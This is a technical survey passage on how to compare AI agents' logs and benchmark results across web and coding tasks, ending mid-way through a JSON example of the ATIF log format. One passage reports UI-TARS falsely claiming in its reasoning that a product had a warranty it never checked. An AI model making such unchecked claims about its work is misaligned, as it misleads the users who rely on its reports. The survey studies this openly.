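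In *WebGraphEval*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the logs of 4,768 attempts by six agents at WebArena's 812 tasks into one vocabulary. Some of the attempts came from WebArena's public leaderboard and others were new runs. The researchers then combined the attempts at each task into a graph to see which routes the agents shared and where they tended to fail.

### From sentences to a graph

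Each entry starts as a description in ordinary language, with the address of the page. A language model receives the description, the task and the earlier steps, with instructions to split the description into sentences and rewrite each one as a standard call. The vocabulary has nine calls: click, type, select, scroll, hover, wait, open an address, go back and refresh. "Clicked on the 'Submit' button" and "press Submit" both become `click(text='Submit', element='button')`.

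The number of translated actions therefore depends partly on how the scaffold's developers worded the log. "Clicked the origin field. Typed Boston." becomes two calls, while "Entered Boston as the origin" probably becomes one. The instructions ask the model to split up actions that are described together, but this only works if the description mentions them all. The vocabulary also has no call for a drag, a key press or a script.

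Qian and colleagues then merge translated entries that are nearly identical, using a measure of similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{sim}(a_i, a_j) = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(a_i, a_j)}{\max(|a_i|, |a_j|)}$$

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and $|a|$ is the number of characters in a text. Two entries merge if their similarity reaches 0.9.

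Suppose that two agents press the same button in the flight search, but one log calls it "Search" and the other "Search flights":

- `click(text='Search', element='button')` has 38 characters.
- `click(text='Search flights', element='button')` has 46 characters.

Turning the first into the second takes eight insertions (a space and the seven letters of "flights"). The similarity is 1 − 8/46, or about 0.83, so the entries stay separate even though the agents did the same thing.

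Now suppose one agent picks the right date and another picks the wrong one, giving `click(text='12 May', element='date')` and `click(text='13 May', element='date')`. Both have 36 characters and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/36, or about 0.97. They merge, and the graph represents the mistake and the correct choice as the same action. No threshold works for both pairs, because the pair that should merge is less similar than the pair that shouldn't. Qian and colleagues suggest that later versions could compare meanings instead of characters.

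Each group of merged actions becomes a node in the graph, and an edge connects each action to the one that followed it. The graph also records how often agents used each edge and how often those attempts succeeded. A frequently used edge that almost always leads to failure is a "trap", as when many agents click a misleading link.

### How reliable the translation is

People agreed with the rewriting of 376 of 411 sampled actions (91%). This is a good result for single actions, but errors add up over an attempt. If errors are independent, the chance of translating every action correctly is about 64% for an attempt with five actions and 24% for one with 16. As with LLM judges, researchers also need a separate agreement rate for each agent, since a model may translate one scaffold's descriptions better than another's.

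The language model also labelled each action as necessary or unnecessary for the task. People checked 520 of these labels and agreed with 404 (78%). This is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than the 78% suggests, because the model labelled 76.7% of all actions as necessary. If people would label a similar share as necessary, a program that called every action necessary would agree with them about 77% of the time.

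The graph's edge count raises a further doubt. The graph has 45,656 edges, which equals the number of actions plus the number of attempts (40,888 + 4,768). An attempt with $n$ actions has $n + 1$ transitions once a start and an end are added, so adding up the transitions in every attempt without merging any would give the same total.

The node count fits this reading. One start node and one end node per task would account for 1,624 of the 40,431 nodes, leaving 38,807 for 40,888 actions. That is about 5% fewer nodes than actions, close to the 5.6% of nodes that Qian and colleagues report as merged. If the edge total counts distinct edges, the agents almost never shared a transition, and a trap edge would rest on a single attempt. The total may instead count every use of an edge, and then it doesn't show how much the routes overlapped.

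Either way, few nodes merged, and the graph alone doesn't show why. The agents may have taken different routes, or the translation may have left the same action described in different words, as with the two search buttons.

### Step counts after translation

After translation, the average length of an attempt still differs between agents by a factor of about three. IBM CUGA, IBM's agent for business use (Marreed, Oved and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*), averaged 5.3 steps, while Browser Use averaged 15.6. These steps must be translated actions, because multiplying each agent's average by its number of attempts and adding the results gives almost exactly 40,888, the total number of translated actions.

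| Agent | Steps per attempt | Labelled necessary | Necessary steps per attempt (calculated) | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jace.AI | 5.6 | 73.7% | 4.1 | 64.8% |
| IBM CUGA | 5.3 | 80.6% | 4.3 | 59.0% |
| Learn by Interact | 6.0 | 72.9% | 4.4 | 54.2% |
| UI-TARS | 13.2 | 82.0% | 10.8 | 38.7% |
| Browser Use | 15.6 | 74.7% | 11.7 | 28.1% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 6.4 | 74.1% | 4.7 | 28.0% |

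Even with unnecessary steps removed, the table shows about 11 steps per attempt for Browser Use and UI-TARS, and between 4.1 and 4.7 for the other four agents. The tasks were nearly the same for all six, so the two agents' logs may divide the same work into smaller steps. The gap could also come from detours that the labels missed. The model labeled each action based on the task and the earlier steps, without knowing what came next, so it may have called each step of a detour necessary.

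WebGraphEval and Online-Mind2Web also rank the agents differently by number of steps. In WebGraphEval, Browser Use has more than twice as many steps as OpenAI's agent. In Online-Mind2Web, OpenAI's Operator took many more steps than Browser Use, relative to the human reference. The two studies use different tasks and software, and Online-Mind2Web averages only successful attempts, while WebGraphEval includes failures. If an agent fails because it gives up early, the short attempt therefore lowers its average in WebGraphEval but isn't counted in Online-Mind2Web.

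### One-step successes

On 91 tasks, at least one agent apparently succeeded in a single step. Qian and colleagues attribute this to action granularity or to pages that were already filled in. The agent had little to do only in the second case, and a reader can't tell from a one-entry log which case occurred unless the entry records what the agent found on the page.

Qian and colleagues describe the 91 cases as about 13% of all successes, but 91 is 4% of the 2,180 successful attempts. The 13% would be about right as a share of the tasks that at least one agent solved. All six agents failed 99 tasks, which leaves at most 713, and 91 is 12.8% of 713. The 13% could also be correct as a share of successful attempts if several agents had one-step successes on the same tasks, though there would then be about 283 such attempts instead of 91.

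These cases also affect the paper's measure of step inflation, which divides the length of an attempt by that of the shortest successful attempt at the same task. A one-step success in the denominator would make every other agent look wasteful. Qian and colleagues exclude such anomalies when they look for the shortest path, but smaller differences in granularity still distort the ratio.

Average inflation was 2.14 overall and 3.18 on simple tasks, but only 0.60 on very complex ones. Qian and colleagues attribute the low figure to survival bias, because only very efficient attempts succeed on the hardest tasks. Survival bias could bring the ratio close to 1, but not below it, because no successful attempt can be shorter than the shortest successful one.

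The most likely explanation is that the average includes failed attempts. If the shortest success took ten steps and another agent gave up after six, the ratio is 0.6. Qian and colleagues report that 37% of failed attempts ended earlier than the successful ones. They may instead have removed very short successes when choosing the shortest path but kept them in the average. In either case, a low inflation figure doesn't show that an agent was efficient.

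### Success rates that disagree

Qian and colleagues used an LLM judge to decide whether each attempt succeeded, based on the task, any reference answer, the agent's final message and the translated actions with their page addresses. The gap between the judge's success rates and the developers' own figures varied widely. IBM had published a score of 61.7% for CUGA, and the judge gave it 59.0%. Jace.AI's published score was 57.1%, and the judge gave it 64.8%. OpenAI reports 58.1% on WebArena for its *computer using agent*, but the judge gave it 28.0%.

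A missing final message or a vague action description could lead a judge to mark a successful attempt as a failure, but nothing published shows that this happened to OpenAI's agent. Random variation in the judge doesn't explain the agent's result, because each agent's success rate was nearly the same across three rounds of judging. The judge could still have repeated the same mistake in every round, and the two human checks covered the rewriting and the necessity labels but not the verdicts on success.

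The gap may have other causes. WebArena's own grader can check the state of a site, which this judge couldn't see. The browser may also have mattered. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) reports that the company tested its model in Operator's browser instead of a Playwright browser because the model navigates with the visible search bar and the back and forward buttons. If Qian and colleagues reran the agent in a browser without these controls, it could have failed tasks that it completed in OpenAI's tests.

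WebArena's grading is also disputed. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that a review of 229 WebArena tasks found errors in the descriptions or answers of 75 and grading problems in another 59. Developers have responded by changing the benchmark. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a commercial agent, corrected some tasks and replaced literal text matching with a method that accepts small differences in wording. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) notes that Qwen-UI-Agent's more recent score of 73.6% also came after its developers corrected some answers and graders. Two published WebArena scores may therefore measure slightly different things.

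*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) handles this more openly by keeping the benchmark's original verdicts and publishing both the original and corrected scores. Its reviewers examine every failed attempt and change it to a success only if the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements and the grader was at fault. Because they review only failures, their corrections can raise a score but never lower it. To find out why the figures for OpenAI's agent differ, researchers would need to apply WebArena's grader and the LLM judge to the same attempts, then have people review the cases where the verdicts differ.

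### Graphs of coding agents

Log entries are easier to translate when they already follow a strict grammar, as the commands of programming agents do. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a graph named Graphectory and applies it to 4,000 attempts to fix reported software bugs. The attempts came from two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each running four models on 500 problems.

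OpenHands often puts several commands into one step, such as changing folders and then running a Python program. Graphectory splits such a step into separate commands and gives each distinct combination of command and arguments one node. A repeated command returns to the same node, but the edges keep the order of the steps, so the graph still shows the repetition.

Graphectory also assigns commands to phases: localisation (finding the fault), patching (changing the code) and validation (testing the change). Some commands have only one purpose, but the phase of others depends on context. For example, running a test counts as localisation before any change to the code and as validation afterwards. Two researchers and GPT-5 labelled the commands separately, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

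Liu, Chen and colleagues give an example in which SWE-agent fixed the same bug with two models, taking 15 steps with Devstral and nine with DeepSeek-V3. With L for localisation, P for patching and V for validation, the phases were:

$$\text{Devstral: } L_5\,P_5\,L\,P\,V \qquad \text{DeepSeek-V3: } L_6\,P$$

The small numbers count consecutive actions in the same phase. If we drop them, the sequences become LPLPV and LP, which shows that DeepSeek-V3 never tested its change. This comparison is much less sensitive to granularity than a step count, because five small localisation entries and one large one both become L. But it requires every entry to belong to a single phase or to contain enough detail for someone to split it. An entry such as "Fixed the bug" could cover all three phases or only one.

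*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) shows how much of a log's length can be formatting. With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent's raw logs averaged 144,587 lines, about 72 times the OpenHands average of 2,004. After translation, SWE-agent's graphs were smaller than OpenHands's, averaging 46 nodes compared with 60.

Counting nodes also introduces a bias, because it counts a repeated action only once. Merging repeats shortened the graphs by 10% to 28% on average, depending on the scaffold and model, and the largest reduction was for SWE-agent with Devstral. Comparing only node counts would make that combination look more efficient than it is, so a researcher measuring efficiency should also count the steps along the edges.

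Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool relies on rules written for programming, so web agents would need different ones. A program can split a chain of shell commands at fixed symbols, and each command has a documented function. Clicks have no such symbols or documentation, and pressing a button might run a search, save a form or pay for an order. A web version could use page addresses and button names to assign phases such as searching, comparing and ordering, but researchers would have to check the rules on each kind of site.

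### Grouping actions into sub-tasks

Another approach is to make the units larger. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this on a small scale in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. To identify which earlier event led an agent to a particular action, they convert logs from several sources into one format and treat a tool call and its result as a single unit. A log that stores the two separately then has the same number of units as one that stores them together.

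*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares 48 recordings of professionals with 64 of agents on 16 office tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page. The human recordings included every key press and scroll, and averaged 5,831 actions. Merging consecutive key presses, consecutive scrolls and rapid pairs of clicks reduced the average to 981.

Wang, Shao and colleagues report that the agents averaged 33.8 actions, 96.6% fewer than people. With the unmerged recordings, the same calculation gives 99.4%. They note in a footnote that even the merged actions are not equivalent, because a person's typing action may contain a short phrase while an agent's contains an entire file. The agents did work differently, mostly by writing programs, and they took 88.6% less time, which doesn't depend on the merging rule.

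To compare how people and agents worked, Wang, Shao and colleagues divide each recording wherever the screen changes sharply. A language model then merges neighbouring segments that belong together into steps and describes the purpose of each step. For example, adjusting column widths, making a header bold and adding borders might become one step, formatting the sheet. Steps are merged into larger steps in the same way, so each large step contains smaller ones, down to single clicks and key presses.

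A language model classified the actions as matching the stated purpose in 93% of the human steps and 96% of the agent steps. Its labels agreed reasonably well with people's (Cohen's kappa was 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

How similar people and agents appear depends on the level of comparison. At the top level, human and agent recordings shared 83.0% of their steps according to the main text, but an appendix table gives 74.6% for all pairs and 84.4% when comparing agents that finished the task with people who worked without AI. One level down, agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who used programs and only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. Larger units make different ways of working look alike, so readers can learn little from an agreement rate unless they know the size of the units.

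The method would need changes for web tasks. To merge segments, it uses a language model to judge whether two screens show the same software. If researchers applied this rule literally to an agent that worked only in Chrome, a search for flights and the booking that followed would become one segment. Researchers would need to base the boundaries on the website or the purpose of the page.

Grouping also depends on knowing what the agent did. ChatGPT's agent and Manus, two commercial products in the study, displayed a written thought and a screenshot for each step but not the action they executed. Wang, Shao and colleagues inferred the actions from the thoughts and describe the names they assigned as best guesses. These guesses may be good enough to identify a sub-task such as searching the web, but not to count clicks.

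### What translation can't restore

Translation can combine small steps into larger ones, but it can't recover steps that a log never recorded. WebGraphEval's instructions would turn agent C's one-line summary of the flight search into one call, or perhaps two. A language model could expand the summary into ten plausible clicks and typing actions, but they would be made up. The summary would have been the same if agent C had opened a results page directly by its URL and taken only three actions.

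The argument applies to any translation method. Let $x$ be everything the agent did, $f(x)$ the log its scaffold wrote and $m(x)$ the quantity a researcher wants to compare, such as the number of browser actions. If two runs $x$ and $x'$ produce the same log but have different values of $m$, then no rule $g$ can calculate the right value from the log for both:

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{and} \quad m(x) \neq m(x') \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{no } g \text{ gives } g(f(x)) = m(x) \text{ and } g(f(x')) = m(x')$$

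A measure is therefore comparable across a group of agents only if researchers can compute it from the least detailed log in the group. For the three agents, this gives:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agents that can be compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser actions | 10 | 10, after unpacking three entries | unknown | A and B |
| Model calls | 10, if the log marks each call | 3 | unknown | A and B, if A's log marks calls |
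| Reported sub-tasks: nonstop search, sorting | both | both | both | all three |

Translation makes A and B comparable, but including C limits the comparison to the last row, where all three agents are equal. That row doesn't show whether any of them browsed around the site first, and it relies on C's own account of its work.

It would be better to compare A and B by their actions, and all three only by what C's log supports, than to keep C in the action comparison by estimating its actions. Researchers could make such an estimate by assuming, for instance, that each sub-task took C as many actions as it took A and B. But this assumes that C browsed like the others, which is what the comparison was meant to test.

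Sometimes no log is the least detailed in every respect. For example, one may have screenshots but no list of actions, and another the reverse. Researchers then have to find a measure they can compute from both. They might use the pages an agent visited, if the screenshots include the address bar and the other log stores each page's address.

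## Recording every agent with the same instrument

Researchers who can still run the agents can record every run in the same way from outside the agent, instead of relying on the logs that scaffolds write. The recorder can be a shared harness, the website itself or a person watching the screen. If agent C searched for flights under such a recorder, it would no longer matter that its own log has only one line.

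### A shared harness

BrowserGym and AgentLab standardise most of what surrounds the model. BrowserGym gives all agents the same kinds of observation and carries out their actions through the same browser software. Each benchmark has a suggested list of actions and step limit, such as 10 steps for the small exercises in MiniWoB and 30 for WebArena. AgentLab stores every run in the same format.

With this setup, researchers can change the model and keep everything else the same. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran six models this way in 2024. On one set of office tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 39.1% and GPT-4o completed 8.5%. Differences in logging can't explain the gap, because both models used the same software.

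Even with a shared interface, steps can differ in size, because a researcher can let the model write scripts instead of choosing single operations. Models may also read different material. BrowserGym supplies the full page, but each agent's developer decides how much of it to pass on. An accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens, and AgentLab's tools can cut the page from the bottom to make it fit. A reader can still check what was cut by looking at the stored prompts.

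AgentLab can also repeat the actions of a stored run on the same task and show how the new prompts differ from the old ones. If they already differ at the start, the website or the software has probably changed since the stored run. This check is useful before comparing a new agent with an old log.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) standardises much less. A developer wraps the agent in one Python function that takes a task and returns an answer, and the agent keeps its own prompts and actions. HAL records the calls to the model, whichever company provides the model. Its team ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000 and published the traces. Model calls and tokens are recorded in the same way for every agent, but the format of browser actions still depends on the scaffold. A shared recorder can also repeat one mistake across many agents, as HAL did when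 it counted some calls twice.

HAL's lighter approach has the advantage of keeping agents closer to their original form. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser Use, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so running every model in just one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models. The scaffold can also affect cost. SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. If double counting had inflated only the larger figure, the gap would still be more than fourfold, although part of it comes from the models' prices.

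A commercial agent has its own browser, prompts and list of actions. When researchers move its model into BrowserGym, they replace all of these, so the result describes the model in BrowserGym and may not apply to the product. Even HAL's team had to modify scaffolds to let them call models from different companies and to keep failures from going unnoticed. Researchers can't include a product that has no programming interface.

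### A website that records its own state

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) let each agent keep its own action format and put the recorder in the website. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted sites, including a mail service, a shop, a calendar and an accommodation booking site.

Behind each site is a formal model of its states and transitions (a Markov decision process), similar to the one that Zhou and colleagues use to describe WebArena. A state covers the agent's position on the site, such as the current page and filters, and the information the site has revealed. When an agent clicks a button, the page passes the click to this model, which calculates the new state, and the site redraws the page to match. The site can therefore record the whole run as a sequence of states and meaningful actions:

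$$s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n \quad \text{where} \quad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is an action such as "open thread" or "add to cart". The entry is the same whether the agent clicked at a screen position or named a page element. A click that misses its target leaves no entry.

Suppose the travel site in the invented flight search worked this way and treated each of these as one action: setting the origin, setting the destination, picking the date, ticking "nonstop", searching and sorting. The runs of agents A, B and C would then each have six entries. The site's developer still chooses the level of detail, and another developer might have divided the same work into ten actions, but the choice applies equally to every agent.

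Chung and colleagues tested three small open models and three larger ones, with a limit of 50 turns. They counted an agent as having found the right item if it was the last item the agent opened before its final action. They measured how often agents found the right item and how often they then completed the task.

| Agent | Task success | Found the right item | Completed the task after finding it | Interface steps | State changes |
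|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 | 10.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 22.1 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 19.7 | 10.0 |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 14.3 | 9.3 |

The three small agents have nearly the same success rate but different weaknesses. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl, but GUI-Owl more often completed the task once it had found the item. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in finding items, which is based on 1,800 tasks. The gap in completing tasks is less certain because it is based on only 800 to 900 attempts per agent. Fara explored the least of the three and had seen a smaller share of the relevant information than any other agent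 when it took its final action. The contrasts are sharper on individual sites. On the accommodation site, UI-TARS found the right listing in 51.1% of tasks but completed only 17.4% of those.

The last two columns show how much an ordinary step count can exaggerate differences between agents. GUI-Owl took 44% more interface steps than OpenAI's agent but made only 4% more state changes. Most of its extra steps either changed nothing on the site or were parts of a single change, such as clicking a field and then typing in it. UI-TARS has the longest runs by either count, so the counting method doesn't explain their length.

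Chung and colleagues treat the number of interface steps per state change as a measure of how efficiently an agent operates a page. Anthropic's agent did best, with 1.5 steps per change, but it received a list of page elements that it could select by reference, while the other agents had only screenshots. Since GPT-5.4 can return several actions in one call, the ratio for OpenAI's agent depends on how the software counted these batches, but the count of state changes does not.

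Because all the agents move through the same set of states, researchers can also line up a successful run and a failed run of the same task and find the last state they shared. For every agent, the most common first mistake was opening the wrong item. GUI-Owl also often went wrong by applying a filter (31% of cases), and Fara and UI-TARS by starting another search (30%). Lining up runs this way would be hard with logs from different scaffolds, where two entries may describe the same page in different words.

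### Short paths in the mail task

In one WebStep task, Priya Patel has sent several similar emails, and the agent must find the one whose body mentions "ProjectAlpha006" and star it. Two other emails from her serve as decoys. The site recorded these actions:

| Action | Reference path | Fara | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for "Priya Patel" | open the right email | search for "ProjectAlpha006" |
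| 2 | open the first decoy | search for "ProjectAlpha006" | star the right email |
| 3 | close it | open the right email again | go to the starred folder |
| 4 | open the second decoy | star it | |
| 5 | close it | | |
| 6 | open the right email | | |
| 7 | star it | | |

Both agents succeeded. Neither opened the decoys, and UI-TARS never opened the email it starred. Chung and colleagues' conclusion that the agents acted without sufficient information seems too strict, because their own measure of information gathering credits a search that contains the deciding word and returns the right item. Many people would search for the code word too. However, UI-TARS could have opened the email to check whether the word was in its body, as the task required, or in another field that the search covers.

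The example also shows that a common unit doesn't fix every problem with efficiency ratios. UI-TARS took three actions against a reference of seven, a ratio of 0.43, although Chung and colleagues describe their reference paths as the shortest possible. The reference path is the shortest only for an agent that inspects both decoys first. Whoever sets such a reference has to judge how much checking the task needs.

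In a similar mail task, UI-TARS again took three actions, while OpenAI's agent took 14 because it searched by sender and read messages in three threads. The same site recorded both runs, so the difference is in how the agents behaved. The extra reading didn't change the result, but skipping checks can lead to mistakes. When asked to buy a dress with a two-year warranty, UI-TARS opened one product and added it to the cart without scrolling down to the warranty, though it claimed in its reasoning that the dress had one.

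### Missing reasons

UI-TARS's false claim about the warranty appears only in the agent's own output. The site can record that it displayed a product page, but not which parts of the page the model read or what it concluded from them.

A site's record also doesn't show why an agent stopped. When Fara had to book the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool, it found the right listing, reached the "Confirm and pay" page and ended the run, because its developers had trained it to stop before entering personal or payment details. In another run, Fara opened the right code repository but clicked beside the star button. In both cases, the record of state changes would show the right page and no final action. To distinguish the deliberate stop from the missed click, a researcher needs the click coordinates or the agent's reasoning.

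For the success rates in the table, Chung and colleagues count a run as successful if the agent reached the right item with enough information to act but didn't take the final action. This is fair to an agent that won't make payments without its user, but it means the 35.7% for Fara isn't the share of tasks it finished. WebStep also stores screenshots and the position of each click, and its viewer displays them beside the state changes. A reader can use the site's record of state changes to compare agents, and the screenshots and click positions to investigate individual runs.

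WebStep's sites are also simpler than most of the web. They use invented data and have no personalised recommendations, third-party content or pages that change while the agent is reading. The researchers left out dragging, keyboard shortcuts and opening a page directly by its address, and switched off outside search engines. An agent whose main advantage is finding shortcuts would have little chance to use it. The results are good evidence of how these six agents differ on these sites, but the differences may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

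### Closed products on an instrumented page

A test site can record commercial products too, because they have to visit its pages like any other user. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a site that noted typing, scrolling, mouse movements and changes to form fields, then sent seven agents to book a flight, shop and write in a forum. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The purpose was to tell agents from people, but the records also show how differently the same text can reach a page:

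| Agent | How it usually fills in a text field |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | pastes the text with a keyboard shortcut |
| Atlas | triggers a paste event without pressing keys |
| Claude for Chrome | sets the whole text, with one change event |
| Manus and Browser Use | press a key for each character |
| Skyvern | sets most of a long text at once, then types the last 20 characters |

Raw page events are therefore a poor unit for comparing agents. On the flight form, Browser Use also triggered about twice as many change events as the other agents, because its code clears each field before filling it. A site that records "origin set to Boston" avoids these differences, so WebStep's larger units work better.

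Researchers also have to make sure the recorder doesn't alter what it measures. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test site that recorded six agents. The site kept the events in the page's memory and normally sent them only when the agent left or hid the page. Sending them continuously would have mixed the recorder's network requests with the agent's.

A site can also reveal behaviour that an ordinary log might miss. On one of Kang and colleagues' pages, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a certain panel, so the page could show whether an agent found the button with the mouse or directly in the HTML.

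### A person watching the screen

Researchers can't add a recorder to Booking.com or Amazon, but they can record the screen while an agent uses those sites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for doing this consistently. For each task, the researchers save a video, the time taken and the agent's final answer, and people then decide whether the agent succeeded.

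The rules respond to problems with WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Developers had tested their agents on it in different ways and published the scores. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible and had people review only the runs that their automatic grader hadn't passed, which could raise the score but not lower it. Skyvern's developers changed a task from finding a five-star recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars. Agent-E's developers ran their tests from India and counted CAPTCHAs as failures, while most others didn't report either detail.

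Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks and standardised the following:

- **Wording.** Each task names the website the agent must use, and an answer found elsewhere counts as a failure. "Book a hotel" became "find a hotel" where the task didn't require a reservation.
- **Dates.** A script sets dates relative to the day of the test, such as 20 days ahead, so that every agent has to move equally far through a calendar.
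- **Outside problems.** A person may solve a CAPTCHA, and researchers may repeat a run after a website failure, but not after an error or software bug in the agent.
- **Grading.** Written criteria for each task describe what counts as success, including acceptable variations in the answer.

Annotators using these criteria agreed in 95.9% of cases. This suggests that the criteria are clear, though not that every verdict is right.

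Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on WebVoyager. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. With 535 tasks, the margin of error is about four points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap. However, the two tests differed in several other ways.

The tasks were harder in the new test. Akkil and colleagues judged that about 15% of the original tasks hardly needed a web agent, because a model could answer them from memory or with a simple search. They replaced such tasks, and about 10% of the new set needs deeper reasoning, more navigation or changing information. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If Operator had passed all the easy tasks, removing them would lower its score from 87% to about 85%:

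$$\frac{0.87 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} \approx 0.85$$

If Operator then failed all the harder tasks, its score would fall to about 76% (0.9 × 0.85). So the harder tasks probably don't explain the whole gap, assuming Operator did equally well on the rest.

The requirement to use a particular website may account for some of the remaining difference. Under the original wording, an agent that got stuck on a recipe site could search Google and still pass. Differences in grading may also contribute, but Akkil and colleagues list OpenAI's grading method as unknown, along with where it ran its tests and how it handled CAPTCHAs. OpenAI also left out an unknown number of tasks, and the tests may have used different versions of Operator. The help with CAPTCHAs and the permitted repeats would tend to raise the new score, so they are unlikely to explain why it was lower.

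The lower figure is easier to interpret because its rules are public, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong for the test OpenAI ran. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which developed Agent-E, a competing agent. They tested only Operator under the new rules, so the study can't show how Operator compares with other agents.

Video works for any product with a visible browser, but it doesn't show model calls, hidden reasoning or any work done outside that browser. It also may not show whether the agent typed a word or pasted it. Akkil and colleagues measured time, which ranged from 29 seconds to about 23 minutes per task, but didn't count actions. To count them, annotators would need rules for what counts as one action, and they would have to leave out anything a person did to solve a CAPTCHA.

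For some products, researchers might be able to record more on live sites by putting the recorder in the browser instead of the website. Five of the seven agents in *FP-Agent* run on the user's own computer, where a browser extension could record clicks and page loads on any site. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run on their companies' servers, so researchers can't install anything in their browsers. Researchers would need to check that the extension didn't change how the agent or the page behaved.

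## Common formats for agent logs

Researchers who can't run the agents themselves have only the logs that other people's software saved. If every scaffold wrote its logs in one format, a single program could read them all. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that raw agent logs follow no standard, although the tools that analyse failures need one. Chen and colleagues had logs that stored interactions as tool calls, dialogue messages or memory records, so they converted every log to a list of entries with two fields, a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and a text.

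The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) is one candidate for a general format. It comes from Harbor, a framework for running and evaluating agents, and is meant for debugging, display, training and evaluation.

### What an ATIF file contains

An ATIF file is JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, and ATIF requires few of its fields. The table follows NVIDIA's *nat.atif*, a set of Python definitions for ATIF version 1.7 adapted from Harbor's definitions.

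| Part of the file | Required | Optional (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | format version, agent, list of steps | identifiers, totals, sub-agents' runs, link to a continuation |
| Agent | name, version | model, definitions of its tools |
| Step | number, source, message | time, reasoning, tool calls, observation, metrics, number of model calls |
| Tool call | identifier, function name, arguments | extra information |
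| Observation | list of results | for each result: its content and the tool call it answers |

The source of each step is the system, the user or the agent. The tool calls are the functions the agent requested, the observation contains the results, and the metrics give tokens and cost. In Harbor's worked example, a user asks for Alphabet's share price, and the agent calls a search function, receives the price and replies. The file gives a total of three steps because it counts the user's question and the agent's reply as well as the search.

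Harbor also supplies a validator, a program that checks whether a file follows the rules. Steps must be numbered from 1 without gaps, times must use a standard notation, and any tool call that a result refers to must exist. Fields meant for agents, such as tool calls, may appear only in the agent's steps.

ATIF has had nine versions, from 1.0 to 1.8. Most of the early changes added optional fields for training, such as the numerical codes of input and output tokens. Version 1.6 matters most for web agents because it added support for images, which gave screenshots a standard place in the log. Version 1.7 added a field for the number of model calls in a step and a way to store sub-agents' logs in the same file. Version 1.8, the current one, added audio. ATIF still has no video type, so screen recordings have to be stored separately.

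### Sub-agents and continued runs

When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, an ATIF version 1.7 file can either contain the sub-agent's whole run or point to a separate file. References in version 1.6 relied on a session identifier, but in version 1.7 a reference with only that identifier is invalid. NVIDIA describes this as a breaking change. Harbor says ATIF follows semantic versioning, under which a breaking change would normally have produced version 2.0. This one was released as 1.7, so a reader can't assume that all 1.x files work alike.

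If the developer in the earlier example of a planner and a worker stored the worker as a sub-agent, the main list would have six agent steps and the worker's lists would together have 30. But according to NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)*, the company's exporter keeps nested agents in the parent's trajectory, which would give a single list of 36 steps.

Long runs raise a similar problem because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Harbor's own agent, Terminus-2, summarises its history when it has fewer than 8,000 tokens of space left (the default threshold). One sub-agent writes a summary, another writes questions about anything missing, and a third answers them. The main agent then continues from the task, the summary and the answers.

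Harbor can store such a run in two ways. By default, it puts all the main agent's steps in one file, which is easy to follow but doesn't show exactly what input the model received after the summary. It can also start a new file after each summary and link it to the previous one.

Some of these files repeat earlier material. The Go project (2026) maintains a package for ATIF, and its test data include a summarising sub-agent's file with steps copied from the parent run. Each copy is marked `is_copied_context`, and the copied agent step omits its token counts so that nobody adds the tokens twice. A script that counts steps across all the files would still include the copies unless it checked for the mark.

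### The flight search as two valid files

Agents A and B in the invented flight search can both store their runs in ATIF. Each file begins with the format version and the agent's name and version, and the user's request is step 1. Agent A makes one model call per action, so its next step contains one click:

```json
{
  "step_id": 2,
  "source": "agent",
  "message": "Selecting the origin field.",
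  "llm_call_count": 1,
  "tool_calls": [
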